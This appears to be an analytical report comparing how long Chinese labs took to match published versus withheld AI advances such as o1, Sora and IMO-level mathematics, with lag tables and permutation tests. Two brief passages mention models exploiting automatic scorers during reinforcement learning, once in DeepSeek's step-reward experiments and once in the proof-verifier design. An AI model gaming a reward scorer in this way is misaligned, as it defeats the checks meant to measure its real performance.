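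Early users also rated R1 close to o1. On 24 January 2025 it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in Chatbot Arena's user rankings, even after an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Second Thoughts suggested that R1's livelier style and visible reasoning had made some people overrate it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the reactions as putting R1 "a notch below o1", and the policy analyst Dean Ball found it much worse than o1 on legal and policy questions.

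The strongest evidence against parity comes from METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. METR found that R1 performed well below o1 on tasks drawn from AI research, which require a model to write code, run it and respond to the results over many steps. R1's training had rewarded it mainly for single answers to self-contained questions, and DeepSeek reported that it could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek had therefore matched o1's reasoning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, but not its usefulness for longer work.

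That fits R1's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above o1-preview and about three points below the full o1. A cleaner comparison is becoming difficult because o1-preview is no longer available through the API and o1 is due to be removed, according to a notice OpenAI later added to its post.

### Did DeepSeek find OpenAI's method?

R1 is clearly the same kind of model as o1. Both were trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, and R1-Zero learned behaviors OpenAI had described in o1, such as checking its work and trying another approach. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" what OpenAI had done. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, but he did not say which ones or what was missing.

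The details could still differ a good deal. OpenAI had invested in scoring individual steps for "Let's Verify Step by Step", and it used a learned scoring function to pick among o1's answers. It might also have rewarded o1 for good intermediate steps during training. DeepSeek tried rewarding intermediate steps but abandoned the method because steps were hard to define and harder to judge automatically, and the model could easily exploit the scorer. DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of an answer. This had worked well in Go, but ordinary text proved to have too many possible continuations.

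Hendrycks argued that replication is much easier for a lab that knows which dead ends to avoid, and gave tree search as an example. DeepSeek's failures suggest that it had to discover this dead end for itself.

Outsiders cannot tell whether R1 reproduced o1's method or reached similar results by another route, because OpenAI keeps the method hidden. (Whether DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs is a separate question.) Whether the methods match makes little difference to the catch-up lag, because R1 used the same kind of technique and scored about as well on the problems it was built for. It matters more for the value of secrecy. If the methods are the same, followers can rediscover a hidden recipe within months. If they differ, a lab can keep its recipe secret and still lose its lead to a lab that uses a different one.

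### How much of the work came after September?

The 130 days from o1-preview to R1 don't measure how long DeepSeek needed to develop a reasoning model. Second Thoughts guessed that DeepSeek began serious work on R1 only after OpenAI's announcement, which would mean the work took at most four months. But DeepSeek had been applying reinforcement learning to mathematics since at least February 2024, and Hendrycks took its papers from that year as evidence that it was already heading towards a reasoning model. OpenAI also had a head start, as rumours of a reasoning project had circulated long before o1.

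DeepSeek's final training runs took less than 12 days in total on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, with about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1. Including the production of training examples, DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the $5.5 million it reported for training V3. The $294,000 leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and Mowshowitz put the true cost of developing R1 in the low millions, perhaps as much as $10 million.

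The recipe also depended on a strong base model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer and did not improve on AIME. It saw large gains only with models of at least 32 billion parameters. V3, the base model for R1, came out less than four weeks before R1. R1's release date may therefore have depended as much on DeepSeek's progress on V3 as on anything OpenAI withheld.

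Amodei also argued that the lag was so short because labs had only begun to use compute for this kind of reinforcement learning, so any company with a strong base model could afford to reach o1's level. He expected this to change quickly as the leading labs spent more. Consistent with his prediction, Chinese labs took longer to match o3, even though DeepSeek had by then published a working recipe for training reasoning models.

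## How long did it take to match Sora from a partial technical report?

Chinese developers demonstrated rivals to Sora within two to four months of OpenAI's first preview, and Kuaishou's Kling reached ordinary users six months before Sora did. American companies took about as long. It is harder to say when anyone matched Sora's quality, because outsiders could never test the model OpenAI previewed, and the rankings that include the released version leave out the first Chinese rivals.

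### What OpenAI explained

OpenAI published its report on 15 February 2024, the day it first showed Sora. Earlier video generators mostly made clips of a few seconds at one fixed size. Sora could make up to a minute of high-definition video, in widescreen, vertical or any shape in between.

One network compresses a video in height, width and time, and a matching decoder turns the result back into pixels. The main network processes blocks of the compressed video, called spacetime patches, the way a language model processes tokens. A still image is a video with one frame, so the same network can learn from both images and videos.

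OpenAI gave neither the compression ratio nor the patch size. Tencent later chose a ratio of 8 in height and width and 4 in time for its HunyuanVideo model, with patches two units high and two wide. At those settings, a ten-second clip of 1280 by 720 pixels, at 24 frames a second, becomes

$$\frac{1280}{8 \times 2} \times \frac{720}{8 \times 2} \times \frac{240}{4} = 80 \times 45 \times 60 = 216{,}000\ \text{patches}$$

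A one-minute clip has six times as many patches as a ten-second clip. If the network compares every patch with every other, it must make 36 times as many comparisons, which is why long videos take so much computation. A lab trying to match Sora had to find out for itself how far it could compress a video before picture quality dropped.

The main network is a diffusion model. In the standard version, which researchers at Berkeley published in 2020, training mixes a clean example *x* with random noise *ε*:

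$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As *t* rises, *α* falls from almost 1 to almost 0, and the example disappears into the noise. The network receives the noisy version, *t* and a caption, and learns to recover either *x* or *ε* (each can be calculated from the other). To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the user's prompt.

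Most earlier diffusion models used a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer that works on patches of compressed images. Peebles and Xie found that image quality improved consistently as they increased computation, either by making the network larger or by cutting the image into more patches. This was the most important published work behind Sora, and Peebles had since joined OpenAI and was one of the Sora report's 13 authors.

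Researchers at Stanford and Google had also applied a transformer to video diffusion in December 2023. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a newsletter article on Sora's launch, therefore described the model as an early use of the design for video, important mainly because it showed that the design worked well.

Videos on the internet rarely come with a full description, so OpenAI used machine-written captions, following its published work on the image generator DALL·E 3. A GPT model also expanded users' short prompts into the same detailed style. OpenAI trained another version of Sora on videos cropped to squares, and that version sometimes left the subject partly out of the frame. Training on videos in their original shapes reduced the problem.

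OpenAI showed the effect of compute by generating the same scenes at three levels of training compute, labelled base, four times base and 32 times base. The improvement was obvious, but OpenAI did not disclose the base amount, the order of the training stages, or the model's size and data. A competitor could therefore draw up a sensible plan but could not tell what the project would cost.

### The first followers

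The Beijing startup Shengshu and Tsinghua University presented Vidu on 27 April 2024, 72 days after Sora. *Vidu* (2024), the technical paper that followed in May, describes nearly the same components as Sora's: a compression network, three-dimensional patches, a transformer that removes noise, and an automatic captioner. The model could generate 16 seconds of 1080p video at a time.

A Tsinghua-led team published U-ViT, the transformer Vidu uses, in September 2022, three months before Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformer paper. The team therefore had its own version of the central component well before OpenAI's Sora report, so the 72 days can't be the time it needed to develop the method. The report may still have helped by showing that the approach was worth a much larger training run.

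Vidu's developers claimed it was comparable to Sora "to some extent". They had no access to Sora, so they gave Vidu prompts that OpenAI had published and printed two pairs of results side by side. Both companies had chosen which videos to show. The comparison is adequate evidence that Vidu was the same kind of system as Sora, but weak evidence of which was better on an ordinary prompt.

Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video platforms, introduced Kling on 6 June. Its press release, reprinted in YCharts' *Kuaishou Unveils Proprietary Video Generation Model 'Kling;' Testing Now Available*, describes Kling as a diffusion transformer with Kuaishou's own compression network. Kuaishou claimed that Kling could generate up to two minutes of 1080p video at 30 frames a second.

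Users got less than the two-minute videos Kuaishou claimed Kling could generate. TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024) reports that Kling was at first open only to invited testers in a video-editing app. The web version released in July made clips of up to ten seconds and required a Chinese phone number, according to The Decoder's *Impressive Kling AI video generator now available internationally* (2024). Kuaishou later opened it to users abroad.

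The table lists the main followers by the date of their first public demonstration. The figures for length and resolution are the developers' own.

| Model | Developer | First shown | Days after Sora's preview | Length and resolution | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidu | Shengshu and Tsinghua, China | 27 April 2024 | 72 | 16 seconds, 1080p | Public from late July, with shorter clips |
| Veo | Google, US | 14 May 2024 | 89 | Over a minute, 1080p | Not public that summer |
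| Kling | Kuaishou, China | 6 June 2024 | 112 | Two minutes, 1080p | Invitation test at once, ten-second clips in July |
| Dream Machine | Luma, US | 12 June 2024 | 118 | 5 seconds | Public at once |
| Gen-3 Alpha | Runway, US | 17 June 2024 | 123 | 10 seconds, about 720p | Paid plans |
| HunyuanVideo | Tencent, China | 3 December 2024 | 292 | 5 seconds, 720p | Downloadable weights |
| Wan 2.1 | Alibaba, China | 25 February 2025 | 376 | 5 seconds, 720p | Downloadable weights |

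By this loose criterion, the first Chinese follower, Kling, came out a few days before the first American ones, Luma and Runway. Runway had sold a video generator since 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025) notes, so it was improving an existing product. All the companies had the same report, so if the missing details were a serious obstacle, they held up American labs about as much as Chinese ones.

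### Preview or product?

OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) announced the general release on 9 December 2024, 298 days after the preview. Kling had been available to at least some users since June, so its lag is 112 days from Sora's preview but minus 186 days from the general release. HunyuanVideo's weights also came out six days before the general release.

The 112-day figure counts, as usual, from the first demonstration, which in this case came with the report. The negative figure compares how soon each company was willing and able to open its model to the public. Yang (2024), a journalist who tried Kling that June, called it the first text-to-video model freely available for the public to test. That overlooks earlier tools such as Runway's, but he was right that Sora was still closed to the public after four months.

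The amount of computing Sora needed was probably one reason OpenAI delayed its release. *Generative Video Takes Off*, a review of the year, reports that Sora could take 10 to 20 minutes to produce a three-second clip. OpenAI released a much faster version, Sora Turbo, and also gave safety reasons for introducing it gradually.

The released Sora was therefore a different model from the one in the preview, with tighter limits. Subscribers on the $20 plan got five seconds at up to 720p, and those on the $200 plan got 20 seconds at 1080p, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its Sora video generator generally available* (2024). OpenAI warned that the released model often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions in longer clips.

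Maximum video length is also a misleading measure of whether a model matched Sora. Kling's claimed maximum of two minutes exceeded Sora's one minute, but neither company's first public product came close to its claim. Even in July 2026, *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (铑科技, 2026) listed 30-second clips among the main advances of ByteDance's next model.

### Independent rankings

The best available test of quality is a blind vote. A site shows two videos made from the same prompt, users pick one without knowing which model made it, and the results go into an Elo score, a rating system borrowed from chess. The chance that voters prefer model A to model B depends on the difference between their scores, *R*:

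$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* reproduces such a ranking, from the voting site LMArena in February 2026. The original Sora scores 1071, give or take 14 points. Kling 2.1 Master scores 1168, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 scores 1171 and Alibaba's Wan 2.2 scores 1130. All three were clearly better than the released Sora, but they came out in 2025 as successors to the models in the table above. The ranking doesn't include the 2024 versions of Kling, Vidu or HunyuanVideo.

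The list can therefore give only an upper limit on how long it took to match Sora. The oldest Chinese model listed is Kling 2.1 Master, from late May 2025, so a Chinese lab had matched Sora at most about 15 months after the preview, or six months after the release. The true date was probably earlier, since Kuaishou had released several improved versions of Kling before then. Google's Veo 2, announced a week after Sora's release, scores 1165, which gives Google an upper limit of ten months from the preview. Luma's Ray 2, from early 2025, is about level with Sora at 1066.

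K-Sort Arena, a separate voting project, provides slight evidence on the first Kling. Wizwand's *Text-to-Video on K-Sort Arena* lists Runway's Gen-3 second, with 33.9 points, and Kling 1.0 fifth, with 32.8. CogVideoX-5B, an open model from Zhipu AI, is third. These results suggest that Kling was close to its American competitors in 2024, but Sora is not listed, so they don't show whether Kling was close to it. IEEE Spectrum quoted a professional user, Ross Symons, who found Kling's human and animal movement "a lot more natural", though this is one person's opinion, independent of the developer.

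### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and disclosed much less about it than about the first Sora. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) promoted more accurate physics, better control, and synchronised speech and sound effects. It stressed pre-training and post-training on large amounts of video but gave no recipe. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, mainly a safety document, described the training data only as "diverse datasets", including public information, whereas the first Sora's card had repeated parts of the February report. The developers discussed spacetime tokens in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, so they had apparently kept the basic representation. The February report had already disclosed that representation, so Sora 2 is best classed as results only.

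Kuaishou announced two days later that its Kling 2.5 Turbo led the video rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The press release, published on Barchart as *Kling AI's New 2.5 Turbo Hits No.1 in Artificial Analysis Leaderboard* (2025), listed Google's Veo 3 and Luma's Ray 3, but not Sora 2, among the models Kling had beaten. In LMArena's ranking the following February, Kling 2.5 Turbo was 119 points below Sora 2.

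Sound may explain part of that gap. Veo 3 scored 1340 in the same ranking with sound and 1256 without it, so a silent model was at a large disadvantage. Artificial Analysis' June 2026 *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* is a fairer comparison because every model on it produces sound. Each score below has a margin of nine or ten points.

| Model | Developer | Release date listed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
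| Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI | September 2025 | 1,072 |
| Wan 2.6 | Alibaba | December 2025 | 1,029 |
| Vidu Q3 Pro | Shengshu | January 2026 | 1,079 |
| Grok Imagine Video | xAI | January 2026 | 1,078 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Kuaishou | February 2026 | 1,099 |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | March 2026 | 1,211 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | Alibaba | April 2026 | 1,211 |

Shengshu caught up with Sora 2 Pro after three to four months, in the same month as xAI, and Kuaishou passed it a month later. Seedance 2.0 then took a lead large enough that voters would prefer it to Sora 2 Pro about 69% of the time. These dates are much more certain than those for the first Sora because the same voters could compare the released models directly.

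But Google had generated video with synchronised sound before OpenAI, with Veo 3 in May 2025, and LMArena's voters rated Veo 3 and the standard Sora 2 exactly equal. If Veo 3 is the model to match, Shengshu's lag is about eight months instead of four. The case still doesn't belong in the published group, because Google hadn't published its full recipe either.

OpenAI withdrew the Sora product on 26 April 2026. Exame's *Fim do Sora abre espaço e impulsiona Kling AI* (2026) attributes the decision largely to operating costs and reports that Kling already had more monthly users than Sora in March, 7.8 million to 4.7 million. In the June ranking, Google's best model was 117 points behind the two Chinese leaders, so an American lab now had to catch up with ByteDance and Alibaba to make the best video generator.

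## Did the withheld advances take longer to match?

In the cases that can be dated, Chinese labs matched withheld advances sooner than published ones. If a match means roughly equal performance, the median lag is 11 months for withheld advances and 26 months for published ones. This comparison includes only eight cases, and changing the starting date of one of them reverses the order of the medians. It doesn't support the idea that withholding a method lengthens the lag, but it is too small to rule that out.

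### Three more cases

OpenAI showed DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021 and published the method the following month. The system compresses each picture into a grid of image tokens, and a transformer learns to predict the words and image tokens as one sequence. In May, less than five months after DALL-E's debut, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) presented CogView, a Chinese model of the same design. They say the two teams reached the idea independently, so the lag is not the time it took to rebuild DALL-E from OpenAI's paper.

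CogView did slightly better than DALL-E on Fréchet inception distance, an automatic measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real photographs. CogView scored 27.1 and DALL-E 27.5 (lower is better). CogView's lead was larger when both sets of images were slightly blurred, at 19.4 to 28.0. This counts here as a strict match, though a weak one, because Ding and colleagues read DALL-E's scores off a chart, raised the contrast of CogView's images before scoring them, and left DALL-E out of their test with human judges. However, the comparison also favored DALL-E in one respect, since each of its images was the best of 512 attempts, while each of CogView's was the best of 60.

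OpenAI described the data and training behind Codex, its model for writing computer code, in a July 2021 paper. *CodeGeeX* (March 2023) describes the closest Chinese equivalent, so the lag was 20 months or less. The paper's date shows that a similar model existed by then, but not that it was as good as Codex, so Codex counts only in the loose comparison.

In the third case, OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Three former medallists had graded its proofs and given it 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. In posts collected in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to check, but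 they did not describe those techniques. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) noted that the approach remained unclear to outsiders, so the case counts as results only.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported the same score for Google in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, this time from the IMO's own graders. Google had clearly done the work before OpenAI announced its result, so the gap reflects only when each company chose to publish.

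ByteDance followed on 23 July with a silver medal. Its Seed-Prover system earned a certified 30 points, and ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that the system proved the first five problems after searching for longer. Seed-Prover is a loose match for OpenAI's and Google's models because it worked in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Human experts translated the problems into Lean (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Seed-Prover*). OpenAI's and Google's models worked in ordinary language and relied on human judges, a difference that *Aristotle* (2025), a paper on another formal system, also notes.

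The strict match came in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, reported that DeepSeek's new model had solved five of the six problems in ordinary language. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training, and it now trained models to score them:

1. A verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it 1, 0.5 or 0. It learns from proofs that mathematicians have already scored.
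2. A second model checks whether the faults are real. Without it, the verifier could earn full reward by guessing the right score and inventing the reasons.
3. The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward depends mostly on the verifier's score (a weight of 0.76) and partly on how accurate its self-assessment is (0.24).

It is unknown whether OpenAI's undisclosed techniques resemble these. The test conditions were also easier for DeepSeek. Its model could refine a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, while OpenAI reported keeping to the contestants' two 4.5-hour sessions. The problems and several sets of solutions had been public for four months, and DeepSeek's paper doesn't say whether the experts who graded the proofs were independent. Under equal conditions, the lag of 4.3 months might be somewhat longer. But other models could apparently win gold as early as July,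 when *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) described a procedure for checking and revising proofs that doesn't depend on a particular model.

### Cases left out

Three other OpenAI products looked like natural additions to the withheld group, but each has a problem:

- **GPT-4V**, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, is part of a model already in the table. OpenAI first showed this ability on the day it announced GPT-4, so a separate row would count much of the same work twice.
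- **GPT-4o's voice mode**, which OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024, has no standard test on which OpenAI and Chinese labs both report scores. Speed and naturalness matter most in a spoken conversation, and a strict match would depend on personal judgement.
- **Deep Research**, which searches the web and writes long reports, was not OpenAI's first. Google launched a product of the same name about two months earlier, in December 2024. OpenAI's version also ran on o3, which has its own row.

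Long context is a borderline case. This report classifies the million-token version as results only because Google withheld its method. It leaves out Claude's earlier 100,000-token version because the only comparison with it is by length.

### The table of cases

The loose criterion is the first Chinese model of the same kind. Almost any chatbot would meet this criterion for GPT-4, so the table instead uses the first time a Chinese developer claimed parity. The strict criterion requires evidence of about equal performance. Lags are in months, and the last column uses the strict criterion where there is enough evidence.

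| Case and date first shown | Disclosure | Loose Chinese match | Strict Chinese match | First match by another non-Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Full method | PanGu-α: 11 | GLM-130B, equal test scores: 26 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo: 14 |
| Mixture-of-experts, January 2021 (loose) or December 2021 (strict) | Full method | M6: 4.6 | DeepSeek-V2, competitive with leading models: 29 | Mixtral: 24 |
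| DALL-E, January 2021 | Full method | CogView: 4.6 | CogView, image-quality score: 4.6 | None before CogView: over 4.6 |
| Codex, July 2021 | Full method | CodeGeeX: at most 20 | Not established | Not established |
| Sora, February 2024 | Partial method | Vidu: 2.4 | Kling 2.1 Master, blind votes: at most 15 | Veo 2: at most 10 |
| o1, September 2024 | Partial method | R1-Lite-Preview: 2.3 | R1, ECI above o1-preview: 4.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, second version: 4.3 |
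| GPT-4, March 2023 | Results only | Ernie 4.0: 7.1 | First Chinese model above it on the ECI: 14 | Claude 3 Opus: 12 |
| Million-token context, February 2024 | Results only | Kimi's trial version: 1.1 | MiniMax-01, RULER score: 11 | Not established |
| IMO gold, July 2025 | Results only | Seed-Prover: 0.1 | DeepSeekMath-V2, equal points: 4.3 | Gemini Deep Think: 0.1 |
| *Later models* | | | | |
| o3, December 2024 | Results only | Not assessed | Kimi K2.5, ECI: 13 | Grok 4: 6.6 |
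| GPT-5, August 2025 | Results only | Not assessed | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests: about 8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 3.4 |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Results only | Not assessed | Vidu Q3 Pro, blind votes: 3 to 4 | Grok Imagine Video: 3 to 4 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Results only | GLM-5.2: 2.3 | None by mid-November 2026: over 7 | Not established |

The main comparison excludes the four later models because they are mostly improved versions of systems higher up in the table. Including them would give a few product lines most of the weight in the withheld group.

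### Medians and ranges

The medians and tests from here on are this report's own calculations, and no outside group has checked them.

| Disclosure | Loose match: median (range) | Strict match: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.8 months (4.6 to 20), 4 cases | 26 months (4.6 to 29), 3 cases |
| Partial method | 2.4 months (2.3 to 2.4), 2 cases | 9.7 months (4.3 to 15), 2 cases |
| Results only | 1.1 months (0.1 to 7.1), 3 cases | 11 months (4.3 to 14), 3 cases |
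| Both withheld levels together | 2.3 months (0.1 to 7.1), 5 cases | 11 months (4.3 to 15), 5 cases |

The published cases have a longer median time to match than the withheld cases under both criteria. Results-only cases were loosely imitated sooner than cases at the other withheld level, but took slightly longer to match under the strict criterion. This reversal means very little because one group has only two cases and the other has three.

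The size of the gap depends heavily on mixture-of-experts. Its strict lag is measured from Google's GLaM, and starting from Mixtral instead would cut it from 29 months to five. The published median would then also be five months, less than half the withheld median. Mixtral is a poorer starting point than GLaM, but the result is fragile because changing one debatable date can reverse it.

Other doubtful choices affect the result less. Sora's 15 months is an upper limit, and a shorter lag would only make the withheld advances look faster to match. Moving million-token context to the published group gives strict medians of 18.5 months for published cases and 9.2 for withheld ones. Adding the four later models leaves the withheld median between 8 and 11 months, depending on when a Chinese lab matches Mythos Preview.

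### An exact permutation test

Lags vary a good deal within each group, so some difference between the groups would appear even if disclosure had no effect. An exact permutation test measures how easily chance could produce the observed difference. If disclosure made no difference, the labels "published" and "withheld" would be interchangeable, and any way of dealing them out among the cases would be as likely as any other. The test goes through all the possible arrangements and counts those in which the average withheld lag is at least as long as the real one:

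$$p = \frac{\text{arrangements with an average withheld lag at least as long as the real one}}{\text{all arrangements}}$$

This p-value is one-sided because the test is only for longer lags in the withheld group. Researchers conventionally treat a value of 0.05 or less as evidence that chance alone does not explain the difference.

With three published and three withheld cases, the number of arrangements is

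$$\binom{6}{3} = \frac{6!}{3!\,3!} = 20$$

The real arrangement is always one of the 20, so *p* can never be lower than 1/20, or 0.05. With six cases, the result would only just reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance even if every withheld advance had taken longer to match than every published one.

On average, the withheld advances were matched sooner than the published ones. In the strict comparison, the average lag was 9.7 months for the five withheld cases and 19.9 months for the three published ones. There are 56 ways to divide these eight cases into groups of five and three, and in 53 of them the group of five averages at least 9.7 months. The *p*-value for the hypothesis that withheld advances took longer is therefore 53/56, or 0.95. The loose comparison adds Codex, and the averages are 2.6 months for withheld advances and 10 months for published ones. Its *p*-value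 is 122/126, or 0.97. Both values are close to 1 because the withheld lags were shorter, not longer. If Mixtral is used as the starting point for mixture-of-experts, the strict *p*-value is still 0.71.

A test for the opposite effect, shorter lags in the withheld group, gives a p-value of 0.07 under the strict criterion and 0.04 under the loose one. The second value is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but it rises to 0.09 without Codex, the case with the least certain date. These results don't show that secrecy helps followers, because the test assumes that the cases differ only by chance apart from disclosure. They also differ in other ways, including age. The four published cases date from 2020 or 2021, while all the withheld ones date from 2023 or later.

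### Chinese and non-Chinese followers

Some advances are harder to match than others, regardless of what the originator discloses. Subtracting the time the first non-Chinese follower took from the time Chinese labs took, as with GPT-4 and its successors, partly corrects for this and gives the extra time Chinese labs needed.

Six of the main cases have usable dates for both Chinese labs and other followers. Among the published advances, Chinese labs took 12 months longer than other followers to match GPT-3 and five months longer to make good use of mixture-of-experts. They were probably the first to match DALL-E, since Ding and colleagues described CogView as the first large open-source model of its kind. Among the withheld advances, Chinese labs took about as long as other followers to match o1, two months longer to match GPT-4 and 4.2 months longer to match the IMO result. Sora is not among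 the six because both of its strict lags are upper limits, although by the loose criterion Vidu appeared 17 days before Google's Veo.

Chinese labs therefore took a median of five months longer than the first non-Chinese lab to match published advances, and two months longer to match withheld ones. The difference between published and withheld advances falls from 15 months to three, so most of the original difference came from advances that labs everywhere were slow to match. Non-Chinese labs also took longer to match GPT-3 and mixture-of-experts than any of the withheld advances. However, the five-month figure for mixture-of-experts is uncertain. If unconfirmed accounts are right that OpenAI used the method in GPT-4, the first non-Chinese match came in March 2023, Chinese labs took 14 months longer, and the median for published advances rises to 12 months.

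Adding o3, GPT-5 and Sora 2 raises the median for withheld advances to about three months. The increase comes from o3 and GPT-5, which Chinese labs matched much later than American ones did.

These six cases form two groups of three, so the test has only the 20 arrangements described above. Because DALL-E's difference is negative but has no exact value, the test ranks the differences from smallest to largest instead of comparing averages. The withheld cases rank second, third and fourth, and their ranks add up to nine. Of the 20 arrangements, 16 give a total at least that high, so the one-sided p-value is 0.80. It stays the same if GPT-4 replaces Mixtral as the first non-Chinese match.

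## Which other differences between the cases affect the lags?

Date is the most serious confound, because it differs between the published and withheld cases and also affects the lag. All the published advances come from 2020 or 2021 and all the withheld ones from 2023 or later, when Chinese labs had more experience and better software. That alone could explain why they matched the withheld advances faster. The other confounds are harder to measure, and they don't all bias the comparison in the same direction.

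### Chinese labs became stronger

In 2020, every lab that wanted to follow GPT-3 first had to learn to train a model of that size. When OpenAI showed o1 in 2024, DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm and was developing a strong base model. An equally difficult technique would have taken Chinese labs much longer to match in 2020 than in 2024. This difference in timing shortens the lags for withheld techniques and can completely hide a real effect of secrecy.

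An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that Chinese labs need 24 months to match a published advance from 2020, and that this lag falls by four months with each later year because the labs improve. Suppose also that withholding a method always adds exactly three months. Eight advances might then have these lags, in months:

| Year of the advance | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
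| 2020 | 24 | |
| 2021 | 20 and 20 | 23 |
| 2023 | 12 | 15 |
| 2024 | | 11 |
| 2025 | | 7 |
| **Average** | **19** | **14** |

The average lag is five months shorter for the withheld advances than for the published ones, even though secrecy slows Chinese labs in every case. The withheld advances are two years newer on average, which shortens their average lag by eight months, while secrecy lengthens it by only three.

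Comparing advances from the same year gives the right answer, since withheld advances took three months longer to match than published ones in both 2021 and 2023. We can't make this comparison with the real cases, because no year has both withheld and published advances.

A cruder correction is to estimate the effect of date from the withheld cases alone. Their strict lags fall by about five months a year, from 14 months for GPT-4 to 4.3 for the IMO result. If that trend also held earlier, a withheld advance from early 2021 would have taken about 26 months to match. The published advances, whose average date is early 2021, took an average of 19.9 months. By this estimate, secrecy adds about six months.

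If the four later models are included, with Mythos Preview counted at its minimum of seven months, the trend is only about three months a year and the estimated effect of secrecy shrinks to about one month. Neither estimate is reliable, because each uses a handful of cases and extends a line to two years before its earliest point, and the lag for Sora is only an upper limit. But a modest correction for date would reverse the raw result, so the shorter lags for withheld techniques are poor evidence that secrecy fails.

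It is also unclear whether Chinese labs kept gaining after 2024. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, reports that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025. Mint's *A year after the DeepSeek crash, markets face a new Chinese* (2026) reports instead that it narrowed around R1's release and then widened again.

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap shrank much more dramatically, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in 2026. But the two figures are hard to compare. According to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), the 2.7% comes from Arena's preference ratings, where the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so a percentage difference means little. If the ratings work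 like ordinary Elo scores, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

### Which techniques labs withhold

Labs have the strongest reason to withhold techniques that are valuable and hard to work out. If they choose on that basis, the withheld techniques would take longer to match because they are harder, even if secrecy had no effect. This bias would make secrecy look more effective than it is, so it can't explain why the withheld techniques had shorter lags.

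A technique's value could instead shorten the lag, because competitors put more people and chips into matching something they badly want. This probably happened with o1, whose results led other labs to set up teams to replicate it. The overall direction of the selection bias is therefore uncertain.

Whether OpenAI withheld a technique probably depended more on the date than on the technique. After 2022 it became more secretive about nearly all of its flagship methods, not just the difficult ones, though it still explained more about Sora than about o1.

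Another selection effect arises because the table includes only withheld advances that their originators showed to the public. If a lab finds a cheaper way to train its models and never mentions it, followers don't know there is anything to match, and outsiders can't date the advance. Such secrets might last for years, and leaving them out makes secrecy look less effective. Finding them requires different evidence, such as signs that one lab gets more out of its chips than another.

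### How much compute an advance needs

A shortage of chips lengthened the lags for GPT-3 and GPT-4, because both required very large training runs for their time. OpenAI published GPT-3's techniques but withheld GPT-4's, so the shortage lengthened lags in both groups and its effect on the comparison partly cancels.

By contrast, compute probably shortened the lag for o1. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms used about a twentieth of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques in early 2024, and use more than half now. These figures support Amodei's argument that the lag was short because this stage of training was still cheap.

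Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its figure for o1, 4 × 10²⁵, is ten times as high but much less certain. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. If both figures are right, DeepSeek came close to o1 in mathematics with a tenth of the compute.

Epoch AI also puts the compute disadvantage of many Chinese labs at roughly tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. These two companies spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still had to pay to find out what works despite learning from American labs. Epoch AI thinks technique can't make up for a gap of this size, but says reasoning models may be an exception. R1 is therefore weak evidence about what followers can do with less compute in other cases.

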